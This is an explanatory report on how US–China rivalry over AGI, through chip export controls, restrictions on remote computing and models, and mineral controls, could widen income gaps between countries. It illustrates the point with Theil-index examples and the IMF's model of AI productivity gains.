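# Unequal AGI benefits between geopolitical blocs and the effect on global inequality

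## What the concern is and how global inequality is measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable mental work at least about as well as people. If such systems make the countries that use them much richer, global inequality will depend partly on which countries get to use them, and for what. Two blocs of states with aligned security and technology policies now compete over AGI, one around the United States and one around China. Most low- and middle-income countries belong to neither bloc or have only loose ties to one. The concern is that rivalry between the blocs will leave these countries, and perhaps the losing bloc, with a smaller share of the gains than they would otherwise have had.

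### Two ways rivalry could widen the gap

The argument about access is that restrictions on AI widen the income gap between countries. A government fears that a rival will use advanced AI against it, so it limits who may buy AI chips, rent computing power or use the best models. Companies add their own limits. Firms, hospitals and ministries in the affected countries then work with AI that is weaker, more expensive or some years behind. Their productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) grows more slowly than in countries with full access. Incomes tend to follow productivity, so they grow more slowly too.

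The argument about military priorities starts from the same fear but concerns budgets. A government that expects AI to decide wars puts money, chips and engineers into military uses, which leaves less for diagnosis, teaching, crop advice or climate work, both at home and in aid programmes. Poorer countries lose the most because they rely most on others to develop and pay for these civilian uses. They lose both income and services that income figures don't measure.

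Either argument can fail at any step. Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says in the Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) that developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit. If small, cheap tools do most of the useful work, a ban on the best chips does a poor country little harm. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter in the Bank's World Development Report 2026, is more pessimistic. It argues that anyone can download an open-weight model, but running one at scale requires either a domestic data centre full of chips that the major powers control or a cloud provider based in one of a few countries. The two positions are compatible only as long as modest models on modest hardware are good enough, which is much less certain with AGI.

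The military argument has had less attention. The World Bank's closest discussion of it, in *AI's Political Impact*, is about governments that try to build their own chips, models and data centres to avoid depending on a foreign power. Every country that does this gives up economies of scale, which makes the next country's attempt even more expensive, and the spending competes with health and education. This shows how rivalry can lead poorer countries to divert their own money from social spending, but it is not evidence about what the great powers' military spending displaces.

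AI could also widen the gap without any rivalry. The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* points to rich countries' better infrastructure, poor countries' weaker safety nets, and the threat automation poses to the factory and call-centre work that has helped poorer countries grow. The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) makes a similar case, separating a "capability gap" (who can build and use AI) from a "vulnerability gap" (who gets hurt by it). To attribute a wider gap to rivalry, one therefore has to compare the outcome with what AI would have done without that rivalry.

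### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in how strict they are and in what they measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is stricter than requiring them to perform about as well as people. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) defines AGI by use instead of ability, as a gradual shift in which autonomous systems come to perform a substantial share of scientific discovery, economic coordination and administration.

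The difference between a test of ability and a test of use matters for inequality, because AGI that counts as having arrived everywhere on the day a laboratory builds it could be in use in California decades before it reaches a rural district in Chad. Lechuga López and Lara make the related point that more intelligence brings diminishing returns once electricity, roads or trustworthy institutions become the bottleneck. For example, a system may design an excellent farm policy that no ministry can carry out.

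As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, planning and carrying out long tasks independently, either alone or in large teams. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI in some form. These models are close to AGI in several fields when judged by ability, though much of the world is still far from it when judged by use.

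### Splitting inequality into two parts

Economists have several ways of putting a number on inequality. The Theil index suits this subject because it splits exactly into a part for gaps between countries and a part for gaps inside them:

T = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ) + Σ sᵢ Tᵢ

Here sᵢ is country i's share of world income, pᵢ is its share of world population, Tᵢ is the Theil index among its residents, and ln is the natural logarithm. The sum on the left measures inequality between countries. It is zero when every country's income share equals its population share, because each ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0. The sum on the right is the average inequality within countries, weighted by their shares of world income.

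In a world of two countries, the rich one might have 20% of the people and 60% of the income, and the poor one the rest. The between-country part of inequality is then 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or 0.66 − 0.28, which is about 0.38. If AI raises the rich country's income share to 70%, the between-country part rises by about half, to 0.88 − 0.29, or about 0.58.

Because the within-country part of the Theil index weights each country by its share of income, it can fall slightly without any country becoming more equal. Suppose the index is 0.3 inside the rich country and 0.5 inside the poor country, and that neither changes. The within-country part starts at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. After the shift it is 0.36, because the rich country, which is more equal, now has a larger weight.

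*The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) applies this kind of split to consumption data for 194 countries and economies. Differences between countries made up about 70% of global inequality in 2000 and have shrunk since. The authors expect inequality within countries to account for more than half of the total by the mid-2030s, though the title of their chart puts it above half already. They prefer consumption to income because surveys in poor countries capture it more reliably. But consumption excludes the profits that owners of AI companies reinvest, so this measure could miss most of a large gain at the top.

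### Relative gaps, absolute gaps and poverty

The Theil index measures relative gaps, so it does not change if everyone's income doubles, although the absolute gap in dollars doubles. Absolute poverty depends only on how many people fall below a fixed line. These three measures can move in different directions, and much of the disagreement over whether AI "increases inequality" comes from people having different ones in mind.

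In the second row of the table below, total income in the two-country example grows by half while the rich country's share rises from 60% to 70%. In the third row, the rich country's income grows by 20% and the poor country's by 40%.

| | Rich country, income per person | Poor country, income per person | Ratio | Gap in dollars | Between-country Theil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30,000 | $5,000 | 6.0 | $25,000 | 0.38 |
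| Most gains go to the rich country | $52,500 | $5,625 | 9.3 | $46,875 | 0.58 |
| The poor country catches up | $36,000 | $7,000 | 5.1 | $29,000 | 0.32 |

In the second row, people in the poor country are 12.5% better off on average, and some have probably climbed out of poverty, but both gaps have widened a lot. In the third row, the dollar gap grows even though the poor country is catching up by any ordinary standard.

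Actual gaps are larger than this. Average income is about €3,800 a month in North America and Oceania and €300 in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the *World Inequality Report 2026*. A 1% rise in the richer region adds €38 a month, and Sub-Saharan incomes would have to grow by almost 13% to match that. The absolute gap will keep growing for some decades under any plausible AI policy, so it is a poor test of whether rivalry does harm. The income ratio and the number of people in poverty are more informative.

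### Convergence and its stall

Poorer countries began to close the relative gap with richer ones late in the twentieth century, after the long divergence that followed the Industrial Revolution. Catch-up growth strengthened from the late 1980s, and the Center for Global Development dates "absolute convergence" from 2000. This means that poorer countries grow faster on average than richer ones, without adjusting for schooling, investment or institutions. China led, followed by India, much of South-East Asia and Eastern Europe. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues estimate that the average American consumed about sixteen times as much as the average Indian in 2000 and consumes eight times as much today. Over the same period, the ratio of average consumption in the world's top tenth to that in the bottom half fell from about 40 to 18.

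Extreme poverty also fell. According to the World Bank's *Poverty* page, around 2.3 billion people lived on less than $3 a day in 1990, compared with 811 million in 2026.

Much of this progress has stopped. The share of people in extreme poverty, about one in ten, has not changed since 2019. The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) estimates that 243 million more people would have escaped poverty had the pace of 2000–2013 continued. To compare incomes, the Bank's economists measure output per person in groups of developing countries as a percentage of the level in advanced economies. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) projects that by 2028, developing countries other than China and India will, as a group, have gone nearly a decade without narrowing the gap. Fortune (2026), citing the same forecasts, reported that nearly half of developing economies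 have failed to narrow it since 2019.

This fits with the falling inequality that Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find, because their figures count people rather than countries, and China and India hold more than a third of humanity. Growth in those two countries can reduce global inequality for years while most poor countries stagnate. Those poor countries are mostly the third countries in the argument about access.

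AI did not cause the stall. The World Bank blames a series of shocks since 2019, most recently the energy crisis that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Debt makes it harder to recover. Government debt across developing economies has risen from under 40% of GDP in 2010 to over 70% (World Bank, 2026). If the gap widens further over the next few years, AI will be one of several possible causes.

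Income per person in developing economies is only about 12% of the advanced-economy level, according to the World Bank's January 2026 forecasts, which BusinessDay reported in *Says global growth to remain steady over next two years*. Even if it grew two percentage points a year faster than in advanced economies, a wide margin by recent standards, it would take about 72 years to reach half their level. That is why hopes for AI are so high. The World Bank thinks AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, provided they fix power, connectivity, skills and institutions first.

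### Where advanced AI is built, and who sides with whom

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models, and Chinese laboratories make the best open-weight ones. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML. Only 32 countries host the kind of data centres advanced AI needs, and the United States, China and the European Union have over half of the most powerful ones, according to University of Oxford research cited in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The United States alone has almost half of the world's data centres of all kinds, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026).

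The United States and China also take around 65% of investment across the AI value chain, according to a World Economic Forum and Bain estimate that Digital Watch reported in *WEF paper warns of widening AI investment gap*. The ranking is different for patents, with China at 69.7% and the United States at 14.2% in Okolo and Raji's figures, but patent counts are weak evidence of who has the best models. Developing countries hold many of the raw materials, but World Bank economists point out in *AI's Political Impact* that a mine gives a government little bargaining power without the plants to process what it produces.

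The blocs are loosely defined. The closest thing to a membership list for the American bloc is the list of signatories to Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. India joined in February 2026, and the European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the declaration by August 2026, and 35 countries that had signed a separate statement on widening access to AI. Early signatories tended to rely on the United States for defence and trade, and few were developing countries. That has changed somewhat since June, when Argentina, Chile, Paraguay and several other Latin American states signed.

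The Chinese side has the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African states and twelve Asian ones, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also lists Indonesia and Pakistan. Eight more countries followed at the end of the month, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China presents its cheap, open models as a public good that could narrow the global gap in AI, a direct appeal to countries worried about access.

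Kazakhstan and Singapore have signed up to both, while more than a hundred countries have signed neither. Signing does not by itself get a country any chips, because the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding and the US government still decides through its licensing rules who may buy the best American hardware.

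## How states and companies restrict access to advanced AI

An advanced AI model depends on a long supply chain. Toolmakers build the machines that make chips, chipmakers supply data centres, AI companies train models in those data centres, and customers use the models over the internet. A government or company can cut off access at any of these points, though some access gets past every restriction. The United States controls most of the chain and acts mainly through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that decides which goods, software and technologies need an export licence. China's power lies mostly in the minerals that chips and data centres need.

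### Chip-making tools

A country that cannot buy the best chips may try to make them, so the United States also restricts chipmaking machines. Since 2022 it has worked with Japan and the Netherlands, which also have leading toolmakers, to keep advanced equipment out of China, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. The most important machine is the extreme-ultraviolet scanner, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells it, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China.

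American export law gives allies a reason to cooperate. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence even for a machine that a foreign company builds abroad, if American technology went into it. When BIS widened this power in December 2024, it offered exemptions to countries that adopt similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes these exemptions as a reward. BIS also added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to its Entity List of buyers that need a licence for American technology.

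The controls are only partly effective because Chinese chipmakers already own many slightly older machines, which can produce usable AI chips at a higher cost. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero reports in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that two leading Chinese chips, from Huawei and Cambricon, still perform 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. She also notes that their designers must compete with phone and car companies for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's main advanced chipmaker. Few third countries could build a leading chip factory even with free access to the machines, so this restriction has little direct effect on them.

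### Chips

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly since. In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). As a result, most third countries can now buy the best American chips without a licence, if they can afford them.

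The United States then loosened its policy towards China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each chip model to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

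Many chips reached Chinese companies through their offices abroad. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had required a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, wherever the buyer was located. Enforcement lapsed for about a year under the Trump administration, until BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that the requirement still applied. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) cites an industry source who estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips were exported during the lapse. If this single anonymous estimate is even roughly right, lax enforcement let through far more chips than a few smugglers could have.

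Restricted chips can also reach blocked buyers through resale. On 24 November 2026 the United States blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia reportedly totalled $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

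### Computing power rented from abroad

Companies can use chips they don't own by renting computing power, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and 2014 was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import into China. For example, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, reportedly had remote use of around 2,300 leading chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). According to figures that Garcia Herrero cites, rented foreign computing makes up an estimated 23% of China's total computing power in 2026, and about two-thirds of that rented computing comes from South-East Asia.

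The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The administration acted through a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November.

Under this rule, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is, and it also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, Iran and North Korea, but also very poor countries such as Sudan.

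BIS defines "significant" by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would have been about three times the threshold even if they were only H100s. Garcia Herrero thinks the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre, but a Sudanese company is unlikely to come near it.

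Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work across several sites. Operators that already served the listed companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that those that don't get one "face future export restrictions".

BIS also now requires a separate licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The table shows how the rules apply to invented cases.

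| Case | US licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys advanced chips for its own data centre in Malaysia | Yes |
| An American cloud company buys the same chips for a data centre next door | No, if the exporter files reports |
| A Kenyan company buys the same chips for its own use in Nairobi | No |
| A Japanese data centre buys chips to rent the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI company | Yes |
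| The same data centre buys chips to rent the equivalent of 500 H100s to that company, its only Chinese customer | No |
| The same data centre buys chips for a Chinese shopping site that only uses them to recommend products | No |

The rule's different treatment of Malaysian and American companies matters most for global inequality. Both may be honest buyers serving the same Malaysian customers, but only the Malaysian company has to wait for US government approval. The rule also makes it harder for companies in the four South-East Asian countries to design their own chips. Garcia Herrero expects manufacturers such as TSMC to need a licence to make those chips.

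The exemption for recommendation systems is a likely weak point. Chips used to choose videos for a social media feed can also train a language model, and the data centre's operator has to know which its customer is doing. Hidden ownership is another problem. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), wrote the US rule on remote access to AI chips, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen" this before. The Treasury also leads trade talks with China, so access to chips may now be as much a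 bargaining matter as a technical one.

### Models that companies hold back

Companies also restrict access without a government order. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other countries it does not supply, wherever those companies operate.

Anthropic was even more selective with Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws in software. In April 2026 it gave a preview version only to a small group of industry partners, under Project Glasswing (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The launch partners were large American organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic wanted to let defenders fix important software before attackers had similarly powerful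 tools.

Authorities in Europe, India and elsewhere complained that they were getting access to this kind of cyber defence too late. Project Glasswing helped them indirectly, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, users in India and Europe get the repair too. But national tax offices and electricity grids often run software that no American company maintains. That software stays exposed until someone responsible for it can use a model like Mythos, and the delay becomes more dangerous as attackers' tools improve.

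On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Fable 5, had safeguards against dangerous uses in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted, and only trusted partners could use it.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

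The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and it objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said it had reviewed a demonstration, which found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no AI company can make its safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop almost every new model from leading developers. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. This account comes from a company with a great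 deal of money at stake, and the government has not published its evidence.

Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). These were more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all based in the United States. Fable remained unavailable, according to Constantin (2026) in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return for smoother relations, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its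 frontier models before release and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The 18-day interruption was too short to have a measurable effect on any country's income. But foreign customers learned that a decision in Washington could cut off a tool in one evening. British users lost access along with everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. When the US government began to relax the order, American organisations regained access first.

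Anthropic has since updated both models, and access again depends mainly on the company. The public can use Fable 5.2 in the countries Anthropic serves, but organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November. *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from the software directory TrustList, describes verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, plus a route for business customers through a security product. Verified American public bodies can also use Mythos 5.2 for cyber defence through a government version of Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

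The US did not replace the June order with a general licensing rule for AI models. The AI Diffusion Rule included a control on model weights (a model's trained parameters), but BIS never enforced that control and deleted it in November. A future restriction on a model would therefore probably be another individual order, which is much harder for a foreign hospital or ministry to plan around than a published rule.

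### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation transfers some of a strong model's abilities to a weaker one by training the weaker model to imitate the strong model's answers to a large number of questions. It needs far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch, so it weakens the effect of restrictions on chips.

Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build rival models, and they watch for accounts that seem to be doing so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some members of Congress want the law to treat such copying as industrial espionage.

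This restriction is hard to enforce because a developer's questions can look like an ordinary customer's, and the answers are just text. Third countries may gain when it fails, because anyone who can run Chinese open-weight models can use whatever those models learned from American ones.

### China's controls on minerals and technology

China restricts inputs more than models. Since August 2023 its exporters have needed a licence to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips. It added seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced much broader rules, which would have required individual review of sales for the most advanced chips. Like the American rules on chip-making tools, they would also have covered some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

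Beijing suspended the October rules a few weeks later as part of a trade truce. Washington suspended a rule that extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones, and that suspension was initially due to last until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025). The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Garcia Herrero thinks China's dominance in rare earths still gives it "huge leverage" in the talks.

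China also restricts know-how. It has required approval for exports of recommendation algorithms since 2020, and in 2023 it banned exports of several technologies for processing rare earths. The ban makes it harder for third countries that mine rare earths to build processing plants, which would give them some bargaining power.

### The security case for restriction

The US government justifies its restrictions mainly on military grounds. In the November rule, BIS warned that rivals could use large amounts of computing power to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It is hard to sell AI for civilian use only, because a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help an attacker find them. Restrictions aimed at a country's military can therefore easily deprive its hospitals of useful AI.

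Misuse by criminals and terrorists is a separate concern, and it was closer to the stated reason for the June order. It is a good reason for safeguards and for checks on who uses the most dangerous functions, but a weaker reason to exclude people by nationality. Most foreign users are harmless, and excluding them does not prevent misuse by Americans. Anthropic's verification programmes fit the problem better, provided a public hospital in Nairobi has a fair chance of passing them.

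Another argument for restrictions is that slowing rivals gives the leading developers more time to test their models, which could make AI safer for everyone, including countries that lose some access in the meantime. Developers who are a year ahead can spend several months testing a dangerous new model and still be first. If they are only a few weeks ahead, any delay may lose them the lead, so they have a strong reason to hurry.

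A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses it for that purpose, and export controls do not require this. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Someone who values the lead for its own sake will be reluctant to give it up for safety testing.

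All of these arguments also assume that restrictions work. Garcia Herrero expects the November rule to slow Chinese developers, mainly by taking away training capacity. The American Action Forum is more doubtful that export controls are effective. The leaks so far partly support that doubt, but the government also enforced the rules only intermittently, so leaks were to be expected.

### Objections to restriction

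Restrictions aimed at China also hurt third countries. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment. Much of this investment depends on Chinese customers. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or as much as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. A source in Shanghai told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's planned capacity might never be built, but a property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, said that investors had only become "more selective".

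These figures reflect Malaysia's role as a host of data centres more than its own use of AI. A data centre serving Chinese customers brings in rent, construction work and some jobs, but it does not give Malaysian clinics or small firms better AI. If the Chinese customers leave, American cloud companies may take their place. The licence requirement for Malaysian buyers restricts the country's own use of AI more directly, and its effect will depend on how quickly and generously BIS grants licences.

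Brazil faces the same uncertainty. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) says that BIS never explained why it put Brazil on the list, and suggests that the reason is a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a data centre. The requirement is not a general ban, but it could affect the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer as well as private data centres, according to *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026). If the Pecém project is the reason, a dispute about a Chinese company could delay a public supercomputer that has nothing to do with China.

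Third countries also help enforce American law. Malaysia's government has told data centres not to serve the blacklisted Megaspeed companies. Singapore's government said it does not condone companies using their links with the country to break other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Both governments have good reason to cooperate, since they could lose access to chips if they refused.

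Another objection is that restrictions encourage rivals to build their own systems. Chinese chipmakers have more guaranteed customers when Nvidia cannot sell in China, and American toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites a 2024 New York Fed study that found export controls impose significant costs on the American firms they are meant to protect. But China was trying to make its own advanced chips well before 2022, so the controls may have sped up this effort without causing it. Most third countries cannot afford to build a complete alternative, so if American supply looks unreliable, they are more likely to turn to Chinese models, and to Chinese chips as those improve.

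Policy changes since 2025 have made the security case for restrictions harder for affected countries to accept. The United States agreed to consider selling H200s to China, its main rival, in return for a quarter of the revenue, and ten months later began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil. Officials can defend the first decision because the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, and the second because diversion is a real problem. But governments such as Brazil's or Indonesia's may still think that access depends as much on bargaining power as on the security risk.

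## What restricted access does to national incomes

Economists can't yet see the effect of AI restrictions in a country's income figures, because the restrictions are too recent and overlap too much with tariffs and energy shocks. They estimate it with models instead, removing access while holding everything else constant. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a model that covers AI directly and is most useful for estimating effects on poorer countries. Estimates for the two rival blocs come from general trade models, so they are weaker evidence about AI.

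### The IMF model

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start from a country's productivity, which economists call total factor productivity (TFP). They assume that AI raises TFP by a certain amount in one benchmark country, then scale that gain for every other region:

TFP gain = benchmark's TFP gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark's preparedness × benchmark's exposure) × access

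Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that overlap with AI's capabilities more than the median occupation does. This includes accountants but mostly excludes farm labourers. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Among the countries in the paper, scores range from 0.33 in Laos and Myanmar to 0.80 in Singapore. Access runs from 0 (none) to 1 (unrestricted). Because these terms are multiplied together, a country with no access gains nothing from its own use of AI, however well prepared it is.

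Cerutti and colleagues then feed these productivity gains into a simulation of the world economy, in which households save, firms invest and regions trade. Firms invest more when their capital becomes more productive, so output rises by more than TFP.

The size of the benchmark gain is an assumption. AI raises American TFP over ten years by 4.3% in the high case and 1.5% in the low case. Cerutti and colleagues rescaled both figures from earlier simulations for the United Kingdom. Other economists' estimates vary widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates a gain of about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same basic method but expect AI to take over many more tasks, and their median estimate is 6.8%.

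### A worked example

The formula takes one exposure figure for each country, but the paper gives three, one for each broad sector. One way to combine them is to average them, weighting each figure by its sector's share of the country's output.

| | United States: exposure | Share of output | Low-income countries: exposure | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-tradable (construction, health, education, shops) | 0.67 | 68.0% | 0.47 | 51.6% |
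| Tradable (farming, mining, most factories) | 0.43 | 15.6% | 0.17 | 36.5% |
| AI-intensive (finance, computing, pharmaceuticals) | 0.85 | 16.3% | 0.72 | 11.9% |
| Weighted exposure | 0.66 | | 0.39 | |

Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. With full access everywhere, the ratio of the low-income gain to the US gain is (0.35 × 0.39) / (0.77 × 0.66), or about 0.27. The US gain in the high case is 4.3%, so TFP in low-income countries rises by 0.27 × 4.3%, or about 1.2%. If access falls to 0.5, the low-income gain halves to about 0.6%.

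The preparedness figure looks about right, since the eight countries in the low-income group score between 0.33 and 0.40. A footnote in the paper gives 0.38 for the group, which would raise the full-access gain to about 1.3%. The choice of weights matters more, because farming in poor countries accounts for a much larger share of jobs than of output. Only 26% of all jobs there are highly exposed, compared with about 60% in advanced economies. With those two figures in the formula, the low-income gain is only about 0.8%.

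### Results with full access

The table shows Cerutti and colleagues' estimates of how much higher output would be after ten years if every region had full access, compared with a world without AI.

| Region | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
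| Emerging economies in Asia, plus Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| Rest of the world | 2.2% | 0.7% |

Even without restrictions on access, the American gain is twice that of the low-income group. Differences in jobs and preparedness are enough to widen the gap. The true gap may be larger, because the low-income group contains only eight countries, including Bangladesh, Nigeria and Cambodia, while many other very poor countries, such as Chad and Ethiopia, are in the mixed "rest of the world" group, which gains least.

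China scores well on preparedness, at 0.64, but many of its workers have factory jobs that count as barely exposed to AI. Cerutti and colleagues acknowledge that this classification may understate China's gain, because AI could make factory robots much more useful without changing what the remaining workers do.

In the worked example, output in low-income countries rises more than twice as much as their TFP (2.7% against 1.2%), while American output rises only about a quarter more than American TFP (5.4% against 4.3%). This suggests that poor countries get much of their benefit indirectly, through trade and investment, rather than from using AI themselves.

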